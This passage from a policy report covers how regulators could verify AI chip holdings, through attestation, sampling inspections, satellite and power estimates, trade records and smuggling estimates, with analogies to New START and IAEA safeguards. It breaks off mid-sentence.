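Borrowing would be much harder if each chip had an identity that nobody could transfer to another. Advanced AI chips already contain a unique cryptographic key, which inspectors can check through a process called attestation. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip uses its key to compute a response, and the inspector checks that only that key could have produced it. If the same chip responds at one site on Monday and another on Thursday, inspectors can tell that it was moved, so they don't have to visit both sites simultaneously. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using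 printed serial numbers for a quick first check, then confirming the result with attestation, which takes longer and needs the chip to be powered on.

Baker and colleagues warn that actors will probably be able to evade verification that relies on security features inside chips until engineers make substantial progress. Their warning is about proving what a chip computed. Proving which chip is responding is a less ambitious goal and requires less from the hardware, but it still fails if someone can extract the chip's key.

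### New START

For about a decade, the United States and Russia used a similar combination of lists, identifiers and visits to check each other's nuclear forces. The New START treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011, according to the State Department (2025). The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that, among other limits, the treaty allowed each side 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not. This capped a national total spread over many bases, much as a limit on a state's AI chips would.

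Each side had to declare the locations, numbers and technical characteristics of its weapons in a database, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018). Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, which inspectors could compare with the database. The two countries kept the database current by sending each other notifications. They exchanged 1,800 in the first year, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, including one each time a heavy bomber left its home country for more than 24 hours.

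Under New START, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the State Department. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 35 Russian sites, so 18 visits could reach about half of them in a year. Inspecting half was useful partly because Russia couldn't know in advance which half, and partly because the United States also had satellites, which the treaty forbade Russia to interfere with. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left its main factory for mobile missiles, so that the satellites could watch. The Union of Concerned Scientists judged in *Verification of New START* that these measures together would let the United States track Russia's mobile missiles and detect any militarily significant breach.

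AI chips would be harder to check this way. A treaty on chips would have to list perhaps millions of items instead of hundreds. Satellites can photograph a missile silo or a bomber on a runway, but they can't count the chips inside a building, so verification would have to rely more on inspections.

New START also shows how such a system can fail when neither side can make the other readmit inspectors. Both sides stopped inspections in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and inspections had not restarted when Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty's ten-year term could be extended only once, by up to five years, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

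A list of chips would go out of date quickly after a similar break in inspections. The operator in the chip balance example had 131,000 H100s, and it receives 40,000 more each year while retiring 5,000. After a year without inspections, it would have 166,000, and inspectors would never have had a chance to check the 40,000 new ones, which are 24% of the total.

### Testing that equipment works

The sampling rule assumes that inspectors recognize every false rack they examine. The IAEA separates the chance of selecting a false item from the chance of identifying it, and the detection probability depends on both. If inspectors recognize only half of the false racks they examine, a sample of 218 gives them a 67% chance of finding at least one of the 20, instead of 90%. They would need to check 435 racks to get back to 90%. If the false racks pass every check, inspectors won't find them even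 by examining every rack.

The Super Micro indictment describes an attempt to exploit this weakness. According to iTnews' *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China*, prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, as part of a scheme to divert servers to China. They allege that the defendants and others set up thousands of non-working replicas for Super Micro's own compliance staff to inspect. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds that before a Commerce Department check in December 2025, one defendant and a broker allegedly moved labels and serial-number stickers and repacked replicas in the manufacturer's boxes. One defendant also allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

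These remain allegations against two of the three defendants. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ting-Wei Sun has pleaded guilty and that Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges. The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the alleged conduct broke its policies.

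If the allegations are accurate, a larger sample would not have helped, because the inspectors checked labels and the labels matched. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that equipment is operational, look for signs of tampering on labels and confirm the identity of the people who show them around. A stronger test would be to disconnect a sampled server from the network, have its chips attest to their identities and time them on a known calculation. If the server stayed connected, a replica could pass the calculation to real chips elsewhere.

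Boxed servers in a warehouse are the hardest to check, since inspectors would have to unpack them and plug them in. A regulator could list such equipment as unverified until its owner installs it, and limit how long that may take. Otherwise, an owner could claim that chips it no longer has are in storage.

### Choosing how to check each chip

Visiting every sampled rack is too expensive, so regulators need cheaper ways to check some of them. Avellar and Grunewald compare five methods and rate how effective they expect each to be.

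| Method | Main cost | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Inspectors' time and travel | High | Staged equipment |
| Fixed video cameras | Installation | Medium | Faked or altered video |
| Live video walkthrough | Staff time at both ends | Medium | The owner's staff hold the camera |
| Random return request | Shipping, secure storage and trained staff | High | Relabeled or replica chips |
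| Delay-based location check | Under $1 million for chip software, then $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers | High | Works only on installed, connected chips |

These ratings are judgments, and nobody has yet used the last two methods to enforce export controls. On-site inspection has the longest track record and is the only one of the five that lets an inspector open a machine. But BIS's budget is small for the number of chips it has to track, and there is no accreditation system yet that would let private auditors do the work.

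Video makes it practical to look at a few racks at each of 40 sites, but AI can now generate a convincing live feed of a data center that doesn't exist. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose that auditors make unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack. For fixed cameras, they suggest that each one hold a cryptographic certificate and have at least one other camera in view, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on another. Both kinds of video are weaker than a visit because the auditor can't touch the equipment.

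With random return requests, the regulator picks serial numbers from a registry and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. The sampling rule shows why a small number of requests could be enough. If the operator in the chip balance claimed to have all 135,000 H100s in its records but 4,000 were missing, 78 requests would give a 90% chance of asking for at least one missing chip. If only 758 were missing, the same chance would require 410 requests. For comparison, the operator would already be replacing about 600 chips a year at the 0.45% rate that a US research center recorded.

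However, the deadline may allow too much time. Shenzhen is about a four-hour flight from Singapore, so an owner with accomplices could fly a smuggled chip back before handing it to the courier. The risk and expense of doing this repeatedly would deter owners somewhat. Embassy staff would also have to test the chips, since an owner could send a different chip with the right number on it.

Delay-based checks use the time a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the round trip is at most about 800 km, so the chip is no more than about 400 km away. Mainland China is over 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not there. A slow reply is much less informative, because it could result from distance, a congested network or deliberate delay.

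If the regulator estimates distance from ordinary internet speeds, an evader could use a fast private connection to make a chip seem closer than it is. No connection can carry messages faster than light, so the regulator should use that physical limit when ruling out a location. The evader could also try to take over the servers that send the messages. Nvidia is developing a version of the technology, and in March 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would require some form of location check for exported AI chips.

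Delay-based checks are attractive for a large list because the regulator could run them on every connected chip instead of a sample. Avellar and Grunewald would use them continuously, follow up with periodic video checks and save on-site visits for high-risk exports and anomalies. This division seems sensible, but it leaves a gap in verifying an actor's total compute. A chip's reply shows that the chip is real, switched on and somewhere near Singapore, but not which customer is using it.

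### What a sample cannot find

All of these methods start from a list of declared or registered chips, so they test whether the list is correct, not whether it is complete. If the operator with 2,000 declared racks has another 500 in an undeclared building, no sample from the list can include them. The formula's 90% applies only to false entries on the list. Baker and colleagues therefore treat checking the declared uses of compute as a separate goal from showing that there are no hidden data centers.

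A well-checked list still makes hidden chips riskier to own. The Arms Control Association describes New START's identifiers as a way to reduce concerns about hidden stocks of missiles. If chips had to be registered in a similar way, an unregistered chip would be evidence of a violation wherever it was found, and no one would have to prove what it was for. But a regulator would first have to find the building that held the chip, using information other than the actor's declarations.

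## Finding undeclared compute from open sources

An undeclared data center still needs land, electricity, cooling and chips. These leave traces in satellite images, permits, trade statistics and company accounts, which a regulator can compare with declarations, much as the IAEA does for nuclear programs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, has published its methods for studying large data centers this way. It estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. That interval implies that the database misses between 21% and 70% of capacity, even though most owners are not trying to hide anything.

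### Buildings and power

Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from an announcement, a news report or another database, and then studies it in satellite images. Cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish a large AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Images from different dates show when the owner cleared the land, finished the roofs and installed the cooling. Drone video and thermal images can help establish when a site began operating.

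Finding a site is harder than studying one. Epoch AI had read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. It searched free images of the county for recently cleared land and recognized the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. An owner that wanted secrecy would not announce the county and might choose a different design. A regulator with enough images could search a whole country without a tip, but some buildings would still be hard to recognize. For example, Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside and can house tens of thousands of chips, though Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

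Regulators would also need their own expertise in reading the images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyze the images, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies.

Building permits add details that images lack. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so US operators normally need an air quality permit, which gives the number of generators and the power of each. Applications can also include blueprints and the owner's name. But some operators install much less backup power than the site's peak demand, many local governments don't post permits online, and plans change. Quartz reported that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen desert data centers, but such plans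 don't show whether the chips arrived.

Grid operators sometimes publish large new connections. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, did so in 2024, and many of the new customers were data centers. A power contract shows only how much electricity a customer may draw, so measuring actual use requires meter readings. Even exact readings would not identify the chips, and they are rarely public, so a regulator would need legal authority to obtain them, as Malaysia's planned disclosure rules would provide.

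### From megawatts to chips

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much equipment it can serve. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of a cooling unit from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans, and then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit, converts to about 212 MW.

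The method can also produce large errors. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and first estimated the site at 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of its size. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where it had a reference figure, usually from a chip count, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same figures, so this is a weaker test than it seems.

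Dividing power by the IT power per chip gives the number of chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but its share of the server, network and other equipment brings the total to about 1,472 watts. Epoch AI derived this figure from the accounts of CoreWeave, a cloud provider that added 197,000 chips and 290 MW of capacity in 2024. Epoch AI estimates 2,080 watts for Nvidia's later B200 and 2,258 watts for the B300.

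Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2, a Tennessee site owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, at about 946 MW of IT power in November 2026. Only the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle was larger, at 1,037 MW. The table shows what 946 MW could support if every chip were of one type. The National Law Review figures used earlier imply a TPP of about 36,000 for a B200 and 54,000 for a B300.

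| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips in 946 MW | Aggregate TPP | TPP if the power estimate is off by up to 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,472 W | 643,000 | 10.2 billion | 7.3–14.2 billion |
| B200 | 2,080 W | 455,000 | 16.4 billion | 11.7–22.9 billion |
| B300 | 2,258 W | 419,000 | 22.6 billion | 16.2–31.7 billion |

For the same power, a site full of H100s has 41% more chips than one full of B200s but 38% less total TPP. An analyst who knew neither the chip type nor the exact power could only place the total between 7.3 and 31.7 billion TPP. Colossus 2 is easier to estimate than most sites because, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, its chip types and counts are public. At other sites, Epoch AI often infers the chips from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. That would not work if the owner's purchases were also secret.

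A data center's power can be a misleading guide to its computing capacity. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 18% of Colossus 2's power but, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, only 7% of its computing capacity, because Horinger uses Huawei's less efficient chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lowered the estimate of Horinger's power from 184 to 170 MW, and of its capacity from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, measured by peak speed on 8-bit numbers.

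### Owners and users

None of this establishes who owns the chips or who uses them. Epoch AI estimates ownership and use separately. Its *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. It also attributes some jointly owned sites to a single company for simplicity, so its totals would not settle a legal question about ownership.

The estimates start from company accounts. Epoch AI takes Nvidia's revenue, divides it among chip types using the company's comments to investors, and converts each share to a number of chips using estimated prices. Nvidia's revenue from computing products was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. At an average of $30,000 per chip, that would be 3.4 million chips; at $40,000, it would be 2.6 million.

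Epoch AI then divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia said that its five largest cloud customers accounted for slightly over half of its data center revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to help split this revenue between companies, then checks whether the results are plausible given what each company spent on buildings and equipment. For 2025, it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle. Including chips made by Google, Amazon and others, Epoch AI estimates that these five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* ranks Google first among them.

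Estimates of compute use look quite different from estimates of ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five leading AI developers used in December 2025, including what they rented. The table combines these figures with the ownership estimates. The ownership range for Google and Meta covers only Nvidia chips and is derived from Epoch AI's estimate that SpaceXAI owned one-seventh to one-quarter as much Nvidia compute as each of the four largest owners.

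| Company | Owned at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Used by its AI lab (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Very little | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google | About 2.2–3.9 million, Nvidia chips only | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | Very little | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta | About 2.2–3.9 million, Nvidia chips only | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
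| SpaceXAI | About 550,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | No estimate | No estimate |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* states that virtually all the compute OpenAI and Anthropic use belongs to their cloud partners, so a regulator that counted only the chips each company owns would miss nearly all of it. Adding the totals for chip owners to the totals for chip users would count many chips twice, because OpenAI rents some of CoreWeave's chips.

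The intervals also show how much these estimates depend on companies' cooperation. OpenAI has published its total power for three years in a row, and the figure reached 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Google does not publish how it divides its chips among its AI lab, its other products and its cloud customers, so the upper end of its interval is two and a half times the lower end.

### Customs and procurement records

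Customs officials record chips that cross a border even if the buyer never declares them to a regulator. When two countries record the same trade, analysts can compare their figures, as the IAEA does for nuclear shipments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI calls this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

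Part of the gap may have other explanations. An importing country often records where goods were made, while an exporting country records where it is sending them. Servers that went from Malaysia to China through Hong Kong could therefore appear in only one of the two figures. Trade categories can also be too broad to isolate AI hardware. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times the figure a year earlier. But "computer systems" can include ordinary machines, and any AI chips among them might have stayed in Malaysia's own new data centers.

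Records of individual shipments are more precise. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that traders had diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, a tiny fraction of the gap between the Malaysian and Chinese figures. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and smugglers have an incentive to mislabel them.

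Governments could get better data from their own customs services. By March 2025, the United States was asking Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025), but Malaysia still had no list of importers in December 2026.

Public bodies also publish what they buy. Thubron, in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*, describes a review of about 3,800 Chinese procurement records that found some 500 instances of military units seeking Nvidia products. Many of the records were for a single eight-chip server or for rented compute. The US rule of November 2026 sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, and one server with eight H100s has about 1% of that, so a regulator would have to add up 95 such purchases to reach it. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 Chinese firms listed as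 Nvidia partners had won bids to supply blacklisted or military-linked buyers. It also notes that a contract award does not prove delivery, so a regulator would have to check whether the sellers delivered.

### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, published an early estimate of chip smuggling in June 2025. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Listings that gave the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards, which implied around 100,000 H100s in total. The researchers considered these data patchy and probably unreliable. They also modeled the number of sellers and each seller's annual sales, which gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

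Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how much AI compute was smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 combined. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say disappeared from legitimate supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered cases, which gives a median of 530,000. The second follows CNAS in multiplying the number of sellers by sales per seller, then adds chips that users import themselves, which gives a median of 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

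The first estimate depends mainly on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI uses a median of 25% and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If every allegation were true, 300,000 known chips would imply a total of 375,000 at a detection rate of 80%, but 3 million at 10%. The estimate also depends on two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, which account for about 90% of the alleged total. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 might have gone to China, but Epoch AI's calculation allows for the possibility that none did.

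The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents over the same two years, with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The three estimates agree but are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's model of the resale market. If CNAS misjudged a typical seller's sales volume, all three estimates would share the error.

Nvidia disagrees that smuggling matters. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a spokesperson put the diversion in recent court cases at less than 0.5%. This figure counts only smuggling that has reached a court, so it does not contradict Epoch AI's 3%, which also includes an allowance for smuggling that has not.

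### Exposed systems, job advertisements and insiders

On 22 October 2026, the Israeli security firm Lava reported that it had found 32 Nvidia B300 chips, which US rules bar from China without a license, on internet addresses that appeared to be in China. The Information then linked the addresses to China Telecom, a state-owned carrier that Lava had not named. The chips' operators had left Nvidia's DCGM Exporter, a program for monitoring the health of AI servers, open to the internet without a password. Anyone who connected could read each chip's exact model and unique identifier.

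The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports two caveats from Lava. A Chinese IP address does not prove that the chips are in China, because an operator elsewhere can route its traffic through China, and the finding does not establish that anyone broke export controls. The link to China Telecom is also weaker than some headlines suggest, because a carrier assigns internet addresses to its customers. The chips might belong to one of those customers, and another company might be renting them.

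The 32 chips have a combined TPP of about 1.7 million, a seventh of the US threshold. Their identifiers are more useful than the count, because a regulator with a registry of chips could look up who bought them and ask the buyer where the chips went. However, this method finds only careless operators. Lava's worldwide sample contained just over 12,000 chips, and operators could have hidden any of them by changing one setting.

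Job advertisements are another easily obtained source. If a company seeks engineers to run "a cluster of several thousand H100s" in a city where it has declared none, a regulator knows which city to investigate. An advertisement can also show that a company uses a building someone else owns, which satellite images cannot do. But companies sometimes advertise for projects they later cancel, and a company that wants to hide its compute can recruit through a contractor.

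Insiders can know what is hardest for outsiders to learn, such as who is behind a rental contract. A broker who called himself William told reporters about a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese appliance company. Such evidence can also reveal past activity. Epoch AI assumes a fairly high detection rate partly because investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can often uncover earlier shipments.

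But a broker may exaggerate to impress buyers, and a dismissed employee may want revenge. A regulator should therefore ask insiders for details it can check, such as serial numbers, invoices or the location of a server room. It would also have to protect them from retaliation and make clear that a confidentiality agreement does not prevent anyone from reporting a violation.

### Blind spots

The compute of the actor with five providers would be almost impossible to detect from outside. Its 600 H100s at each provider need about 0.9 MW, less than 1% of the power of a 100 MW data center. Epoch AI's margin of error for a site that size is many times larger than 0.9 MW, and renting racks inside the building doesn't change what is visible on its roof.

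Small sites are a second problem. Epoch AI generally includes US data centers only if it expects them to reach about 100 MW, and it has difficulty finding smaller ones. A site just below that size could hold 68,000 H100s, or 1.1 billion TPP, about 90 times the US rule's threshold. An actor needs only 758 H100s to exceed the threshold. These would need 1.1 MW and could fit into part of an ordinary commercial building. Epoch AI's coverage of China is weaker still. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat its Chinese figures as lower bounds because the figures include only verified systems and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure.

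A different company can also start using capacity without any chip moving. SpaceXAI built Colossus 1, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as its user. Outsiders learn of such a change only if one of the companies announces it or has to report it to investors. The smuggling estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* concludes that the US government needs know-your-customer checks or something similar to learn how China uses compute.

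### When outside evidence contradicts a declaration

Even a rough estimate can show that a declaration is wrong. Suppose an operator declares only 100,000 H100s at a site. These need about 147 MW, but satellite images show enough cooling for 400 MW. If that estimate is too high by a factor of 1.4, the true figure is still 286 MW, which leaves 139 MW unexplained. That would be enough for another 94,000 H100s or 67,000 B200s.

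Too little power for the chips an actor has bought can be just as informative. Epoch AI estimates that the Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case bought about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. If the rest were H100s, running them all would take roughly 140 MW, so there should have been a building large enough for Epoch AI to track. According to the indictment, the company could not have stored or used so many servers. A regulator that asked where the servers would run might have uncovered the alleged scheme without inspecting any of them.

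Honest operators will also trigger alarms. If Epoch AI's errors are equally likely in both directions, it will overestimate power by more than a factor of 1.4 at one site in ten. Among 200 honest operators, about 20 would seem to have too much power. Others might have installed cooling for chips that have not arrived, or share the site with tenants that run ordinary servers.

A regulator should first check for its own mistakes by looking for a permit or a newer image, since misidentifying the cooling equipment can produce a large error. Then it can ask the operator for an explanation, meter readings, tenants' names and delivery records. If the operator with 100,000 H100s says that half its halls are empty, its meter should show no more power than the declared chips and their cooling need. A reading of 280 MW would contradict that claim unless tenants account for the difference. In Megaspeed's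 case, the regulator would ask for the serial numbers and locations of the 50,000 missing chips.

If the answers do not settle the matter, inspectors can visit at short notice. Until then, the regulator should keep the inquiry confidential, because an honest operator could lose customers over a public accusation based on a misread photograph. Even after accepting an explanation, the regulator should check the site again later, since empty halls may be full of chips within a year.

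## How nuclear inspectors reach a conclusion about a whole state

After investigating every suspicious site, a regulator still has to decide what it can conclude about the actor as a whole. The IAEA makes this kind of decision about nearly every country each year, using declarations, inspections and outside evidence. It developed its current method after it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program.

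### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards, the IAEA's system of reports and inspections. At Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad, inspectors regularly checked the fuel of Iraq's research reactors and found none missing. Routine inspections covered only agreed points in declared facilities. The IAEA could also request a special inspection elsewhere, but had never done so to look for an undeclared site.

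After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. The inspectors found that Iraq had been working on several ways to enrich uranium (raise its share of uranium-235). At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, Iraq had built a plant that separated uranium with huge electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. Iraq had also done some of its secret research at Tuwaitha, close to the buildings that inspectors had been visiting.

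Checking the declared fuel more carefully would not have revealed Tarmiya, because the plant did not depend on that fuel. Inspectors needed information about the rest of the country and the right to act on it. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the agency's Board of Governors reaffirmed in 1992 that the agency had the right to ensure that all nuclear material in such states was under safeguards. In 1995, the Board added that the system should verify both the correctness and the completeness of declarations. The agency could make some changes under its existing agreements but needed new legal powers for others.

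### What the Additional Protocol added

In May 1997, the IAEA's Board approved the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)*, usually called the Additional Protocol. According to an IAEA brochure, its main aim is to provide assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones. States choose whether to sign it as a supplement to their ordinary safeguards agreement.

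| | Ordinary agreement | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the facilities that handle it | Also uranium mines, waste, fuel-cycle research, and the manufacture and export of nuclear equipment |
| Where inspectors can go | Mainly agreed points in declared facilities | Any building on a declared nuclear site, and other places under certain conditions |
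| Usual notice | 24 hours to a week | 24 hours, or two hours for another building on a site where inspectors already are |
| Environmental samples | Places that inspectors already have a right to enter | Any location the IAEA specifies, though the state can offer an alternative if it can't give access |

The wider declarations give inspectors more statements to compare. If a state exports enrichment equipment, the buyer's government should declare the import when the IAEA asks. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), states must also declare their general plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years, once the government has approved them. A new building that fits none of those plans would give inspectors a reason to ask questions.

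In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces with cloth swabs and send the swabs to a laboratory. Enrichment plants release tiny particles of uranium that are hard to clean up completely. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, so a particle with 60% must have come from enriched material, even if that material is no longer there. Chips leave no such residue after someone removes them.

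A uranium particle doesn't show when it arrived or who made it. In 2003, inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which had not declared making any. Iran said the traces had come in on secondhand centrifuge parts. The IAEA compared the traces with samples from Pakistan, the source of the parts, and the results largely supported Iran's explanation.

The protocol also limits inspectors' access. They can visit many locations only to resolve a question or inconsistency, and a state can restrict what they see to protect commercial secrets.

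### From possible routes to an annual conclusion

The older inspection rules, the Safeguards Criteria, listed what inspectors should do at each type of facility. The IAEA acknowledges that this encouraged inspectors to complete the listed activities rather than focus on their purpose. Under the newer state-level approach, inspectors start by asking how a particular state could obtain material for a bomb.

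Analysts map every technically plausible route a state could take from its starting material to material it could use in a weapon. The IAEA calls this acquisition path analysis. It covers obtaining the material but not designing or building the bomb, and analysts make no assumption about whether the state wants one.

An imaginary state has a uranium mine and a power reactor, but no declared plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. It has at least three routes to material for a nuclear weapon.

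| Starting point | What the state would have to do | What inspectors could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel from the reactor | Remove fuel, disguise the loss and separate the plutonium in a secret plant | Missing or dummy fuel assemblies, purchases of reprocessing equipment |
| Uranium from the declared mine | Divert some of the output, then convert and enrich it in secret | Mine output that exceeds the declared amount, imports of centrifuge parts |
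| Uranium from a secret mine | Mine, convert and enrich it all in secret | Satellite images, trade records, particles near a suspected site |

For each route, the IAEA sets technical objectives, such as detecting the removal of spent fuel within a certain time. Material accounts are very useful for tracking spent fuel, but they can't reveal uranium from a secret mine because it never enters them. Inspectors need to detect only one of the steps a state must complete along a route. If a route had four steps and inspectors had an independent 20% chance of detecting each, they would have a 59% chance of detecting at least one.

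The agency then chooses its inspections and other checks, and puts them into an annual plan. It can adjust how often and how thoroughly inspectors visit according to six "State-specific factors":

- the type of safeguards agreement and the last conclusion the IAEA drew
- the state's nuclear facilities and related technical capabilities
- the technical capabilities of the authority that keeps the state's nuclear accounts
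- the IAEA's ability to use particular measures there
- the state's cooperation
- the agency's past experience in the state.

During the year, a group of IAEA specialists for each state compares the state's declarations with inspection results, open sources and information from third parties, which can include other governments. The IAEA says the overwhelming majority of its information comes from the states themselves and its own inspections. When two pieces of information conflict, the group checks their reliability and may ask the state for an explanation or send inspectors. For example, if a mine's electricity use suggests twice its declared output, the state might explain the difference with records of a second business at the same address.

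The IAEA draws its conclusion once it has completed the necessary checks, dealt with every inconsistency it identified, and found nothing it judges to be a safeguards concern. An unanswered question can therefore prevent a conclusion even if nobody has proved a violation. The agency aims for credible assurance because absolute assurance is impossible.

### What the broader conclusion says

The broader conclusion is the IAEA's finding that ["all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities"]. It applies to the whole state, including any material the state might have hidden. To reach it, the agency must find no indication that declared material has been diverted and no indication of undeclared material or activities. The agency considers this conclusion only for states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all their nuclear material, and an Additional Protocol. The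 narrower conclusion is only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

The IAEA drew the first broader conclusion in 1999. In 2024, it drew the conclusion for 75 states. In its Safeguards Statement for 2025, it also drew it for 75 states, according to El Balad's Arabic summary, *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*.

| States where the IAEA applied safeguards in 2025 | Number | Conclusion |
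|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Iran | 1 | None for material that inspectors could not verify |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated exemption | 11 | None |
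| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | Items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Recognized nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material under safeguards in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreements allow |
| Total | 190 | |

The agency was still evaluating whether the 63 states had undeclared material or activities, which is not an accusation. Ukraine did not receive the broader conclusion because of conditions outside the agency's control, which the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, linked to the Russian invasion.

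The 11 states with an outdated exemption have little or no nuclear material, but the exemption suspends most of the IAEA's rights to check this. The IAEA therefore stopped drawing conclusions for states that kept it. In July 2014, 42 states had the exemption, and four gave it up in 2025. North Korea is not among the 190, and its last IAEA inspectors left in 2009.

### Rebuilding the past in South Africa and North Korea

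The opening stock is the least reliable figure in a chip balance. Inspectors had the same problem in South Africa, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 after running an enrichment plant for years without IAEA inspections. They had to determine whether its initial declaration included all the highly enriched uranium the plant had made.

South Africa gave them the plant's old operating records, access to its sites and interviews with former staff. Inspectors could estimate past production from the uranium that had entered the plant and the depleted uranium, called tails, that remained. The basic calculation is:

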